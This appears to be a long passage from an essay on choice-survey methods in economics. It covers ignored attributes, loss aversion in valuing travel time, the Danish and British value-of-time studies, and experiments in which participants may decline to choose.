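The model can also be wrong. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that it treats a low weight as no weight, because it allows only two values for each coefficient, one of them zero. Suppose a commuter's price coefficient is −0.10 instead of −0.50. She chooses route A with probability 0.79, compared with 0.82 for someone who ignores price, so the model will probably put her in the class that ignores it. But she would pay up to 60 euros to save an hour, while no such limit can be calculated for someone who ignores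 price.

When Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues let the weights vary more freely in three survey datasets, the estimated rates of non-attendance fell substantially, in some cases to zero. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022) also warn in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* that conventional models often inflate the rates. Jiang and colleagues accept that their own estimates may be upper limits.

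*Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments* (Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen, 2012) found in a survey of doctors' prescribing that the doctors' own reports were still a useful indicator of how common non-attendance was. It seems sensible to use both stated and inferred measures and to be wary of any estimate that rests on only one.

### What ignoring the price does to the price of an hour

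Suppose 40 percent of commuters ignore price, and the rest have the usual coefficients of 0.10 per minute and 0.50 per euro, leaving out the minus signs. The average price coefficient falls to

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30

An hour then appears to be worth 60 × 0.10/0.30 = 20 euros, instead of 12. This is approximate because a plain logit model fitted to everyone's answers doesn't just average the coefficients. Solving the equations for the two questions used earlier, in which route A costs 2 or 4 euros more, gives about 18.70 euros. If 40 percent ignored time instead of cost, the average time coefficient would fall to 0.06 and an hour would appear to be worth about 7.20 euros.

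At 20 euros an hour, the bypass in the earlier example is worth 50,000 euros a day instead of 30,000. Whether the higher figure is a mistake depends on why some people ignored the price. If they did it to save effort but care about money as much as everyone else, an hour is still worth 12 euros to everyone. If they really don't mind what they pay, 12 euros is too low, but 20 euros doesn't describe them either, because, as Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues point out, someone with no sensitivity to cost has an infinite willingness to pay.

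Correcting for non-attendance can raise or lower estimates of willingness to pay. Hindsley and colleagues reanalysed two surveys, allowing for a class of people who ignored every attribute. In a survey about restoring a Florida estuary, estimated willingness to pay fell by 15 to 20 percent. In a survey about charter fishing trips, the estimates of what anglers would pay for most of the higher catch limits rose by 14 to 27 percent.

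### People who follow one attribute

Researchers who delete everyone with a dominant preference for one attribute treat these people alike, but a commuter who always chooses the faster route may be doing so for quite different reasons:

- *She refuses to trade.* No amount of money would make her accept a slower journey, which violates continuity.
- *She puts a very large weight on time.* She would give up 15 minutes for 10 euros, but the survey never offered more than 4.
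- *She is taking a shortcut.* She would trade time for money on a real journey, but it is quicker to read one line of the table than two. Her preferences may satisfy continuity, but her answers don't show what they are.

Larger price differences can show that a commuter who keeps choosing the faster route puts a very large weight on time. If she switches once the slower route is 10 euros cheaper, she was willing to trade time for money all along. If she doesn't switch, she might still do so at 50 euros, so no survey can prove that she refuses to trade. Easier questions can show that she was ignoring price as a shortcut, unless she did so because she can't rank the routes. In that case, weighing time against money gives her no answer even when the layout is simple, but looking only at time does.

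Interviews can help, and they sometimes reveal other reasons for a choice. One man in the Dutch study said he could choose only a programme with annual blood tests, because he already had a blood test every year. From his choices alone, an analyst would have inferred a strong preference for annual testing.

There is good evidence that people take shortcuts. Spinks and Mortimer's participants skipped more attributes when the screen showed more of them, although the amount of other information on the screen should not change how much people care about a medicine's price. Jiang and colleagues assigned questions at random, so differences in preferences are unlikely to explain why full attendance, the estimated share of people who considered every attribute, rose from 25 to 54 percent with easier questions. Either the easier questions led people to use more of the information, or the model detects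 attendance better with those questions.

Heidenreich, Watson and colleagues (2018) found contrary evidence in *Decision heuristic or preference?*. They used a survey of managers in Britain's National Health Service about a body that helps employers deal with concerns about a doctor's performance. The managers chose between support packages that differed in advice, facilitation, two kinds of assessment and cost. Of the participants, 330 had contacted the body before and 113 had not.

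Only 5 percent of the experienced managers attended to every attribute, compared with 17 percent of the others. But if people ignore attributes mainly to save effort, the researchers reasoned, the experienced managers should have ignored fewer, because familiar services are easier to think about. Among the experienced managers, 37 percent ignored advice, compared with 12 percent of the others. For clinical assessment, which few managers in either group had used, the gap was less than one percentage point. In discussion groups held before the survey, some managers said that the advice they had received was unhelpful or that they would deal with such problems internally.

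Heidenreich and colleagues conclude that the difference between the groups reflects preferences. Their explanation of the difference is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why 83 percent of the inexperienced managers ignored something. They acknowledge that experience may also give people routines that let them decide without weighing everything. And their model, like the one in the Australian study, may count a low weight as no weight. The explanation matters because the estimated willingness to pay for a support package was 8 to 30 percent higher when the researchers treated non-attendance as a shortcut than when they treated it as a preference.

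### Choosing to avoid regret

Respondents may also use every attribute but combine them in a different way. Caspar Chorus and other transport researchers developed *random regret models*, in which a person compares each option with every other option, attribute by attribute, and picks the one with the least total regret. When an option is worse than a rival on some attribute, and the difference is worth d units of utility, the regret is

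ln(1 + exp(d))

If an option is better than an alternative on an attribute, the regret on that attribute is close to zero, so being much worse on one attribute adds more regret than being equally far ahead on another takes away. The model adds a random term to the total regret, as in the logit model.

Suppose the commuter can choose between three routes that take 30 minutes for 8 euros, 45 minutes for 5 euros and 60 minutes for 2 euros. If the commuter values time at 12 euros an hour, all three have the same utility, so the logit model predicts that each gets a third of the choices. With the same coefficients, the regret model gives the middle route 62 percent and the other two 19 percent each, because the middle route is never much slower or more expensive than either alternative.

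With only two options, however, the models make identical predictions. For each attribute, the regret of the worse option minus the regret of the better one is

ln(1 + exp(d)) − ln(1 + exp(−d)) = d

When people choose between two options, the difference in regret equals the difference in utility, so the regret model fits the answers exactly as well as the logit model. Most health surveys show two options at a time, so researchers can't tell from the data whether people minimize regret or maximize utility. The two models can fit differently only when people see at least three options. In that case, the regret model implies that the price at which a commuter would switch between two routes depends on what other routes are available.

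## What changes when the question is put differently

Researchers can also test the standard model by keeping the trade-off the same and changing only how the question presents it. If the commuter already has a price for 15 minutes, every form of the question should produce that price, apart from random error. If she works out a price while she answers, the form of the question may affect it. In the cleanest experiments, researchers randomly assign each person one form. Other researchers give the same person several forms, which rules out differences between groups but allows an earlier answer to influence a later one.

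### The same minutes in four questions

De Borger and Fosgerau (2008), in *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time*, took the second approach with 2,131 Danish car drivers. Each driver described a recent trip, and a computer generated choices by adding minutes and kroner to that trip or taking them away. The questions came in four forms, with two of each per driver. For a trip that took 40 minutes and cost 50 kroner, they might look like this:

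| What the driver decides | Faster option | Cheaper option | Median value of an hour, all drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to pay for a faster trip | 30 minutes, 55 kroner | 40 minutes, 50 kroner (current trip) | 8.7 kroner |
| Whether to gain time or money | 30 minutes, 50 kroner | 40 minutes, 45 kroner | 14.6 kroner |
| Whether to lose time or money | 40 minutes, 55 kroner | 50 minutes, 50 kroner | 24.9 kroner |
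| Whether to accept money for a slower trip | 40 minutes, 50 kroner (current trip) | 50 minutes, 45 kroner | 38.4 kroner |

In every row, the faster option saves 10 minutes and costs 5 kroner more, or 30 kroner per hour saved. The standard model treats utility as a weighted sum of time and cost, so only these differences matter, and it predicts the same choice in all four rows. But a driver with the median values would take the cheaper option in the first three rows and the faster one in the last. A bypass that saves 10,000 drivers 15 minutes a day would be worth 21,750 kroner a day at the lowest value and 96,000 at the highest. The drivers' budgets can't explain the gap, because the average price difference in the survey was under 9 kroner, a little more than 1 euro.

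The usual explanation is *reference dependence*. People judge options as changes from a reference point, here the trip they described, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. De Borger and Fosgerau's simplest model divides every gain by some factor and multiplies every loss by the same factor. Call the factor k for time and m for money, and let w be the value of an hour without either. A driver who pays for a faster trip gains time and loses money, so both factors lower her price. When she accepts money for a slower trip, both raise it. The four values, in the order of the table, are

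w/(k × m), w × m/k, w × k/m, w × k × m

In the model, the first number times the last equals w², and so does the second times the third. In the Danish data, the two products are 334 and 364, which give values of 18.3 and 19.1 kroner for w. The model has three unknowns for four numbers, so the equality of the two products is its only testable prediction, and it passed the statistical test easily. The estimates imply that a lost minute weighs about 2.7 times as much as a gained one, and a lost krone about 1.6 times as much.

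Reluctance to change from the current trip would also explain the difference between the first and last rows, as would incomplete preferences with inertia. But that reluctance would not explain the difference between the two middle rows, where neither option is the current trip.

The researchers also gave 2,062 drivers a choice in which one option was both slower and more expensive. Seventeen percent chose that option when it was their current trip, but only 4.3 percent chose it when the better option was their current trip. The standard model with equal noise in every question does not explain this difference.

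De Borger and Fosgerau suggest using w for public policy because it doesn't depend on the starting point. They admit that w rests on an assumption they can't check, that people underweight gains by exactly as much as they overweight losses. If people instead weigh gains at their true worth and overweight only losses, the model fits the same four numbers equally well, but the underlying value of an hour is 14.6 kroner, the figure from the choice between two gains. If people weigh losses at their true worth and underweight gains, it is 24.9 kroner. The data support loss aversion well but leave the underlying value of an hour uncertain by a factor of 1.7.

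### Small savings

Drivers also valued each minute less when the time difference was smaller. De Borger and Fosgerau's estimates imply that doubling the difference raises the value of each minute by about 35 percent. A road that saves 10 minutes would therefore be worth about 35 percent more than two successive roads that save 5 minutes each, though the total time saved is the same.

One explanation is that people can do little with three spare minutes. De Borger and Fosgerau offer another, *diminishing sensitivity*, which means that each further minute or krone of change matters less than the one before. If sensitivity diminishes faster for money than for time, people will pay more per minute as both amounts grow, even if their underlying value of time is constant. From their data, De Borger and Fosgerau could determine only the relation between the two rates, not whether sensitivity to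 each diminishes as the theory requires.

### The British national study

The third national study of the value of travel time in the United Kingdom gave respondents the same kind of trade-off in three settings. According to Dekker, Batley and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the Value of Travel Time*, the researchers completed 8,623 interviews in late 2014 with people travelling by car, bus, train and other public transport. Each person answered five questions of each of three types:

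- The *simple task* described two trips by time and cost alone.
- The *reliability task* replaced the single travel time with five typical outcomes, so that respondents could see how much it varied.
- For most respondents, the *conditions task* added the level of congestion or crowding.

*A critical appraisal of the use of simple time-money trade-offs* (Hess, Daly and Börjesson, 2020) compared the answers. The table gives commuters' basic value of time relative to its value in the simple task, before any adjustment for the size of the time change.

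| Task | Car | Train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reliability | 1.60 | 1.24 |
| Conditions, at their best | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Conditions, at their worst | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The last two rows are what we would expect if preferences were stable. People dislike a minute in heavy traffic more than one on an open road, and a question that mentions neither produces a value in between. The reliability task is harder to reconcile with a single value of time, because the same car commuters valued a minute of average travel time at 60 percent more when they saw how travel times varied. Hess and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to cost when a question contains little else. They also point out that a change in average time over several uncertain trips is not quite the same as a certain change in one trip, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the two.

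The size effect changed too. For car commuters, doubling the time difference raised the value of a minute by 32 percent in the simple task, 12 percent in the reliability task and not at all in the conditions task. If the effect arose because people have no use for three spare minutes, it should be the same in all three tasks, so it looks like an effect of the task. But for train commuters, the size effect was about the same in all three. The analysts also tested for a difference between gains and losses 18 times per task, across car, train and other public transport. The difference was significant in six tests in the simple task, five in the reliability task and one in the conditions task.

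In the simple task, 15 percent of car commuters always chose the faster option, but only 1.3 percent did so in all 15 questions. Most of those who seemed unwilling to give up time in the simple task therefore accepted a slower trip in another task, although the richer tasks gave them more reasons to, such as a more reliable journey.

In European studies of this kind, the simple task usually comes first. If it did here, practice may explain some of the differences between tasks.

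### From answers to an official value

The British government needed one value of time for each trip purpose, so the analysts had to make several decisions. They fitted models to the answers from all three tasks, letting the value of time depend on features of the trip and the traveller, such as distance and income. For the official figures, they used the values from the simple task and set the time change at 10 minutes. Dekker and colleagues call the choice of 10 minutes arbitrary, though it matched earlier studies abroad. For car commuters, using 5 minutes instead would have lowered the value by 24 percent, and using 20 minutes would have raised it by 32 percent.

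The analysts adopted De Borger and Fosgerau's symmetry assumption, which removed the differences between gains and losses from the calculation. They then used the models to predict a value of time for every trip in a national travel survey, and averaged these values. They gave longer trips more weight on the grounds that these are more likely to benefit from faster roads and railways. They did not set separate values for car, bus and train outside business travel, since people who value their time highly may choose faster modes.

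The estimated value for commuting rose from £7.62 an hour in the earlier guidance to £11.21. The value for other non-work trips fell from £6.77 to £5.12, and the overall value for business trips fell from £25.47 to £18.23. These estimates became the basis of official guidance in 2017. Writing for the transport ministry in March 2025, Dekker and colleagues reported that the values were still in use and considered robust, but recommended a new study because the evidence was nearly ten years old.

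### The case against the simple task

Hess and colleagues, who have worked on several national studies, doubt that the simple task should be used to set official values at all. Outside toll roads, drivers rarely choose between a faster, more expensive trip and a slower, cheaper one, because a quicker route usually costs less. De Borger and Fosgerau had defended the task by arguing that drivers make similar choices every day. Hess and colleagues are more convincing about the specific choice shown in the survey, though drivers do have long experience of both delays and fuel bills.

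Their second objection is that respondents may fill in what the question omits. A driver who reads that one trip takes 10 minutes longer may picture a traffic jam, and the analyst will then count her dislike of jams as part of the value of time. The British researchers found no sign that travellers who had faced worse congestion or crowding valued time more highly in the simple task, which weakens the defence that people picture the conditions of the trip they described. Such a pattern could be hidden, though, if the people who mind crowds least travel on the most crowded trains.

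Combining results from different tasks creates a further problem. In an example from Hess and colleagues, people value an hour at £10 in a simple task and £15 in a richer one, and the richer task also shows that they dislike a change of trains as much as 15 extra minutes. A planner could count the change as £2.50, using the simple task's value of time, or as £3.75, using the richer task's. The official British method took the first approach for crowding, applying ratios from the richer task to the value from the simple one.

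Richer tasks still leave the value of time uncertain. In Norway's 2009 study, the estimate for short car trips was 84 kroner an hour in the simple task, 47 in a task about congestion and 128 in one about variable travel times. The models differed between tasks and the official report gives no margins of error, but a planner who rejects the 84-kroner estimate still has to choose between the other two. Hess and colleagues concede that nobody knows the right value. They favour richer tasks because these specify what kind of time people are valuing and, in the British data, tended to produce weaker size effects.

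They also argue that even if loss aversion is real, it should not affect decisions about roads that will last for decades, because people get used to new conditions. When Stockholm suspended its congestion charge after seven months, traffic did not return to its old level, which they take as a sign that drivers' reference points had moved. Surveys about long-term choices, which would seem to avoid the problem, give conflicting results. Dekker and colleagues cite Swedish research on income and commuting that found a much higher value of time in long-run choices, and German research that found a lower value when salary stayed the same.

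Even the place where people answer may matter. Norwegian researchers found higher values among people who answered during a trip or where an interviewer had stopped them, and lower values among members of internet panels. Delays may matter more to someone sitting in traffic, or busy people may be less likely to join panels. Because people weren't randomly assigned to these groups, the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

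### Choosing and matching

People's ranking of two options can reverse when they state a number instead of picking one. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic studied this in 1988 with a decision about a polluted beach, which Cailloux and Destercke recount. One programme would clean the whole beach for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48 percent picked the complete clean-up.

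Another 170 people did a *matching* task, in which they filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good. Suppose the missing figure is the cost of the complete clean-up, and someone writes $500,000. Her answer implies that she would prefer the partial clean-up if the complete one cost $750,000. By this method, only 12 percent preferred the complete clean-up at that price.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had predicted the direction. In their account, the more important attribute, here the state of the beach, counts for more when people choose than when they match. Someone choosing can decide by asking which attribute is more important, but that doesn't help her fill in a number.

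Random mistakes are a poor explanation of the difference between the two tasks. If 12 percent of people truly prefer the complete clean-up and everyone is equally likely to choose wrongly, the mistake rate in the choice task would have to be 47 percent to produce the observed 48 percent, so people would be choosing almost at random. If 48 percent truly prefer it, the same kind of mistakes in the matching task would leave the share close to half, not reduce it to 12 percent.

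### Irrelevant numbers

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec went further in 2003 by using numbers unrelated to the goods. They showed 55 students six products, among them two wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with digits above the median named prices 57 to 107 percent higher than the rest. Yet nearly all of them offered more for the better of the two wines. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness" because the level of a person's prices was arbitrary but the differences between them made sense.

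The effect has not replicated reliably. Oscar Bergman and colleagues found a substantial effect in 2010, though it was weaker among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for gambles. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, which measured how much people must be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The effect was much smaller than in the original and not statistically significant. The original figures are a poor guide to how far an irrelevant number moves people's valuations. Prices in a choice survey differ from irrelevant numbers because a respondent may reasonably take them as a hint about what a product costs.

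### Training and feedback

If people give unstable answers because the task is new to them, practice should help, so health researchers often begin with a training question. *Guidance or Misdirection* (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026) describes a survey of 626 Americans with heart failure about implanted devices, in which the training question came with a correction. In that question, patients could choose either of two devices that carried risks and offered no benefit, or no device. More than half of the patients (340) chose a device.

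A random half of these 340 patients then saw a message saying that the device would not improve their daily activities but carried a risk of death or complications, and they could answer again. Of these 170, 71 percent still chose a device. In the eight questions that followed, 73 percent of them chose "no device" at least once, compared with 58 percent of those who had received no message. Their choices also became less predictable, with a scale parameter about a quarter lower.

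The researchers had expected feedback to make choices more consistent. They suggest it made some patients second-guess themselves or worry about repeating a mistake. In their more detailed model, most patients' consistency did not change, while one group became much more erratic and another more consistent. This split is tentative because the model fits 99 parameters to data from only 340 people.

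It is perhaps more informative that the 71 percent kept their answer after an on-screen message. In pilot interviews, three of six patients had also picked a device, but all three called it a mistake when the interviewer asked about it. The 71 percent may not have understood the message, may have believed that a device must do some good that the table left out, or may have preferred any treatment to none. The survey did not ask for their reasons.

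Gentler forms of help can also change preferences. Genie and colleagues cite work by Jürgen Meyerhoff and Klaus Glenk in which practice questions drew people towards the first levels they saw and shifted their willingness to pay. In another study they cite, extra time to think made people's answers more consistent but also changed how much weight they gave each attribute. A researcher who looks only at consistency might conclude that people had found their true preferences, when their preferences may have changed.

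### Constructed, discovered or stable

Psychologists such as Slovic, John Payne and James Bettman argue that people often construct a preference when asked for one. People have several ways of deciding, some quick and some laborious, and the task influences which one they use. This explains the beach experiment better than any rival explanation does, and it fits the car commuters whose size effect disappeared when the question described the traffic. But it predicts little until someone specifies which tasks prompt which ways of deciding. Constructed preferences can also be quite orderly. The Danish drivers' four values satisfied an equation derived from theory, and commuters in Britain consistently paid more to avoid worse conditions.

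The economist Charles Plott proposed instead that people discover preferences they already have. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and become consistent as they practise and live with the results. On this view, a gap between buying and selling prices reflects inexperience. Drivers have long experience of time and money, which counts against this explanation, though less so if the choice on the screen is as unusual as Hess and colleagues say. The heart patients are weaker evidence against Plott than they first appear, because reading a message on a screen doesn't give them the experience of living with a device. His account is hard to test with surveys about imaginary options, because respondents can practise choosing but never live with what they chose.

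Many analysts of choice surveys assume a third possibility, that preferences are stable and answers contain random error. Random error can account for the lower scale after feedback and for much of the inconsistency in repeated questions. It can't account for a fourfold gap in the value of an hour, because a lower scale does not change willingness to pay. De Borger and Fosgerau keep the assumption of a stable value of time but add loss aversion, which distorts that value into four different ones. Their model fits the answers well, but they have to assume the size of the distortion to recover the stable value.

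For travel time, the most plausible reading combines the first and third positions. Commuters seem to have stable views about which journeys are worse but a much less definite idea of what an hour is worth in money, so the way the question is put can influence the price they give. A survey's estimate of an hour's value in pounds therefore deserves less trust from a ministry than its finding that congested minutes are worse than free-flowing ones.

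## Experiments in which people may decline to choose

Commuters may have only a rough idea of what an hour is worth in money, but most choice surveys don't let them say so. Because a forced choice can't show that someone has no ranking of the options, economists have run experiments in which people may decline to choose. The choices are mostly between small gambles or consumer goods that participants might really receive.

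### What to pay someone who doesn't choose

Participants in such experiments usually know that the researcher will pick one of their decisions at random and give them what they chose, so they have a reason to choose carefully. But if a participant answered "I don't know" for that decision, the researcher has no chosen option to give her.

In the 1980s, Cohen, Jaffray and Said let participants answer "I do not know", in which case the experimenter chose for them. About 10 percent of participants showed indecision, according to Nielsen and Rigotti's review of these experiments. People who dislike leaving a decision to a stranger may name an option even when they have no preference. Tossing a coin instead avoids this problem, but some people like coin tosses, and Agranov and Ortoleva found participants who would give up a little money for one. Someone who asks for the coin may therefore be unable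 to rank the options, or may have a complete ranking with the coin toss at the top.

Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer gave participants a list in which each row offered the same gamble against a sure amount of money, with the amount rising from row to row. For each row, participants marked whether they were sure they preferred the gamble, sure they preferred the money, or unsure. The list works like a series of small-improvement tests. Someone with a firm price for the gamble should be unsure in one row at most, while someone with a range of prices will be unsure in several. Of the participants, 87 percent used the "unsure" answer. Those who marked several rows as unsure also had to name one row at which they would switch. Only that row affected their pay, so they had no financial reason to report the rest of the range accurately.

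### Paying for a choice nobody made

Nielsen and Rigotti avoided the coin toss. They recruited more than 1,300 people online, 639 of them for the main experiment, and asked them to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. Another paid $14 and $2 respectively. Participants compared each of these with a series of 25 gambles. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

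The researchers tied payment to these answers indirectly. They told each participant that an algorithm would learn from her answers which gambles she liked, predict which of two other gambles she preferred, and give her that one as payment. The algorithm would ignore any question she answered with "I don't know". A participant who would only be guessing therefore had a reason to say so, because a guess could make the prediction less accurate.

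This incentive is weak because one guess among 50 answers can hardly change the prediction, and participants learned little about how the algorithm worked. But Nielsen and Rigotti tried two very different algorithms, and people answered similarly under both.

In the main sample, 39 percent of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but this answer made up only about 3 percent of all responses. Participants who used it did so for an average of 3.3 of their 50 questions, and one person used it 17 times.

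There is fairly good evidence that people meant what they said. When the two gambles were identical, 93 percent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. People tended to report a tie when the payoffs were similar and to answer "I don't know" when they were very different, as we would expect if large trade-offs are harder than small ones. When asked afterwards, 75 percent of those who had answered "I don't know" said they hadn't known which gamble they preferred.

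Participants could be unsure how likely a verb was or how much risk they wanted to take. Of those who doubted their own estimate of the chance, 43 percent said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36 percent of those who were certain. When the researchers gave other participants the exact chance, 37 percent still said "I don't know" at least once. One person was certain that the chance was 40 percent but couldn't rank 14 pairs. Most of the hesitation therefore seems to come from people being unsure how much risk they want to take.

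For another 200 people, the researchers hid some of the payoffs behind symbols and turned others into small algebra problems. The share who said "I don't know" at least once rose to 76 percent. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people are more often unable to rank complicated options. That may be true, but being unable to work out what a gamble pays is different from knowing what both gambles pay and being unable to decide between them. People also described the same position differently. When two gambles differed only in which unknown amount they paid for a verb, 51 percent called them the same, 36 percent said they didn't know, and 13 percent had a preference.

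Two cancer treatments with six attributes each are harder to compare than two gambles with two payoffs each, so the 3 percent figure is probably too low for many health surveys.

### The same people under forced choice

The participants also answered all the questions in a version that allowed only the first two answers, which some did first and others did second. When people reported a definite preference in the free version, they made the opposite choice in the forced version 14 percent of the time. Ninety-five percent of participants had at least one such reversal. Nielsen and Rigotti call this "indirectly revealed" incompleteness, and if we also count the people who said "I don't know", 98 percent of participants had incomplete preferences.

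That figure claims too much. Suppose everyone has a complete ranking but gives the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time, independently in each version. The two answers will then differ in

2 × 0.076 × 0.924 = 0.14

of cases. The average participant reported a definite preference in about 44 comparisons, and the chance of getting through all of them without a reversal is 0.86 to the power of 44, or about 0.1 percent. Ordinary slips would thus produce at least one reversal for practically everybody. Slips of this size are also plausible, since participants failed to report a preference for a gamble that paid more in both cases 11 percent of the time.

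A better argument that the reversals reflect incomplete preferences is that they were more common on questions where more people said "I don't know" (the correlation was about 0.8). A constant rate of slips would not produce this pattern, but a random utility model could if people are both more hesitant and less consistent when two gambles are worth nearly the same to them.

Forced choices were also less consistent with each other. Nielsen and Rigotti found circular answers, which violate transitivity, in 4.0 percent of forced choices. In the free version, the figure was 1.7 percent for definite preferences and 3.3 percent when ties also counted. Under forced choice, 29 percent of the violations involved a pair that the same person had called tied or unrankable in the free version, compared with 22 percent of the cases without a violation. Such pairs therefore account for only a small part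 of the violations, although Nielsen and Rigotti take them to explain a significant part.

Despite the 98 percent, they conclude that incomplete preferences are uncommon in simple comparisons, so forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well. The commuter example supports this, since the share choosing route A falls only from 62.2 to 61.9 percent if 3 percent of respondents toss a coin.

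### Two urns and a random device

A random device can still provide evidence of incomplete preferences if the researcher chooses the questions well. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) had participants choose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Participants won 15 euros if they drew a ball of their own colour. They knew the mixture in urn A, which changed from all red to all black over 21 questions, five balls at a time. A colleague had filled and sealed urn B, and nobody else knew its contents. Participants could also answer each question with "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then pick one.

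Suppose red is the winning colour. Someone who treats urn B as if it held 40 red balls prefers urn A when A holds 45 and urn B when A holds 35. She is indifferent only when A holds 40, so she should use the random device at most once. Someone who thinks urn B could hold anything from 30 to 50 red balls, and who won't settle on one number, can't rank the urns when A holds 35, 40 or 45, so she may use the device three times. About half the participants used it more than once.

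Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment, in which they replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, to check whether participants had been careless or had ignored small differences. Hardly anyone used the device more than once, which is strong evidence against carelessness as the explanation for the first result. The researchers also estimated how far each person disregarded differences in probability, and found that too few people disregarded them enough to explain that result.

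However, the result of this check seems to conflict with two other studies. A choice between a known gamble and a sure payment depends only on tastes, and people's tastes seemed precise in the check. But Nielsen and Rigotti found that hesitation came mostly from tastes, and Cubitt and colleagues found that most people were unsure about exactly this kind of choice. The difference may be partly due to the answers people could give. Someone who values a gamble at a range of prices, not a single price, can truthfully tick "unsure", but "I am indifferent" would be false, and she may not want a random device to decide for her.

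### Paying a little to choose later

*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Miguel Costa-Gomes, Carlos Cueva, Georgios Gerasimou and Matúš Tejiščák, reports experiments in which some participants could put off a decision. People at the University of St Andrews saw 26 sets of two to five headsets, chosen so that none was obviously the best. Some participants had to pick a headset every time, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one set for each participant, who had to make a final choice from it. One in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had put off that decision lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and those who changed an earlier choice lost £4 or £6.

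According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35 percent of participants used the option to defer. On several measures, people who could defer were generally more consistent when they did choose. Some of this difference would be expected even if people had a complete but noisy ranking, because those who skip the hardest decisions are left with easier ones.

The experiments also included a personality questionnaire about indecisiveness, and its results are harder to explain in this way. Participants who deferred scored as more indecisive than those who never did, and among people who had to choose, the indecisive ones were more likely to make inconsistent choices. The gap in consistency between people who had to choose and people who could defer seemed to narrow as the experiment went on. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that those who had to choose were working out what they wanted, even though they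 received no new information.

In the first experiment, participants could try out the headsets before the final choice, so deferring may have been a sensible way to learn more about them. The second experiment removed this advantage. Even so, the researchers accept that deferral alone can't show that a person's preferences are incomplete.

Gerasimou later extended the design to separate ties from indecision. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, 282 participants saw 50 sets of two, three or four options, where each option was a pair of £10 gift cards. They could tick as many options as they liked. The computer later drew one of the sets, and anyone who had ticked every option in it got one of them at random. Half of the participants could also defer the choice, which cost 30p if the computer drew that set, while changing an earlier choice cost £1.20.

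If people can tick several options or defer, a researcher can distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the options, which look alike under forced choice. If someone finds a bookshop pair and a restaurant pair equally good, and nothing else on offer is better, she ticks both. If she can't rank them, she defers. This reading assumes that people choose only when they have found an option at least as good as all the others. Someone who can't rank the two pairs but ticks both because she is happy to let chance decide would look indifferent.

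*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021) reports on 138 participants who could not defer. Of these, 72 percent came reasonably close to maximizing a utility function that allows ties, and 83 percent of those had at least one tie. The criterion was lenient, since a person qualified if the model fitted after the removal of up to 15 of her 50 choices. But even the most consistent of 10,000 simulated participants who chose at random needed 25 removals.

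*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* compares utility maximization with two models of incomplete preferences across the whole experiment. It gives partial credit to a participant who ticks only one of two equally good options. According to the summary published with the data in May 2026, the three models together explain about 55 percent of participants well, with utility maximization fitting best for 33 percent and incomplete preferences for 22 percent. None of the models explains the other 45 percent or so well, so the experiment is good evidence that some people have incomplete preferences but gives a poor estimate of how many.

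### Error, effort and a taste for chance

How often people decline depends heavily on what happens when they do.

| Experiment | What happened when someone declined | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | The experimenter chose | About 10% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | The participant chose later, at a small cost | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, main sample | The algorithm ignored the question | 39% |
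| Cettolin and Riedl, unknown urn | A fair random device chose | About half, more than once |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | A random device chose, at odds the participant set | 50–75%, in a pattern that suggests a range |
| Cubitt and colleagues | The participant still named a switching point | 87% |

The experiments also used different options and different numbers of questions, so the table can't show the effect of the consequences alone. Still, the figures range from 10 to 87 percent, so nobody should quote one of them as the share of people with incomplete preferences.

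Some people may have declined to choose to save effort. In the second headset experiment, the 50p charge for putting off a choice applied only if the participant won and the computer drew that particular set, so the expected cost was 50p/(4 × 26), or about half a penny. Many people would pay that to avoid ten seconds of thought. The gift-card experiment gave participants less reason to avoid choosing. They often had to scroll down to find "I'm not choosing now", and nobody could leave within the first 50 minutes, so hurrying gained them nothing. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people took 10.5 seconds on average to answer "I don't know" and 8.8 seconds to give a definite preference. The difference is not quite significant, but it doesn't look as though people used "I don't know" to finish faster.

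Someone who can rank the options now may still defer because she expects her ranking to change. In the gift-card experiment, deferring cost 30p and changing a choice later cost £1.20, so deferring was better for anyone who saw more than a one-in-four chance that she would pay to change. Cettolin and Riedl raise a similar objection to an earlier experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, in which people paid to postpone a choice to another session.

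The explanation that people like chance threatens the experiments with random devices most. Nielsen and Rigotti report that Cettolin and Riedl, in a later version of their study, concluded that some participants had incomplete preferences while others liked to randomize. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested why people mix two gambles instead of taking one of them, and found that fewer than 15 percent of observations fitted a real preference for mixtures. If this holds more widely, a liking for chance explains only a small part of the randomizing.

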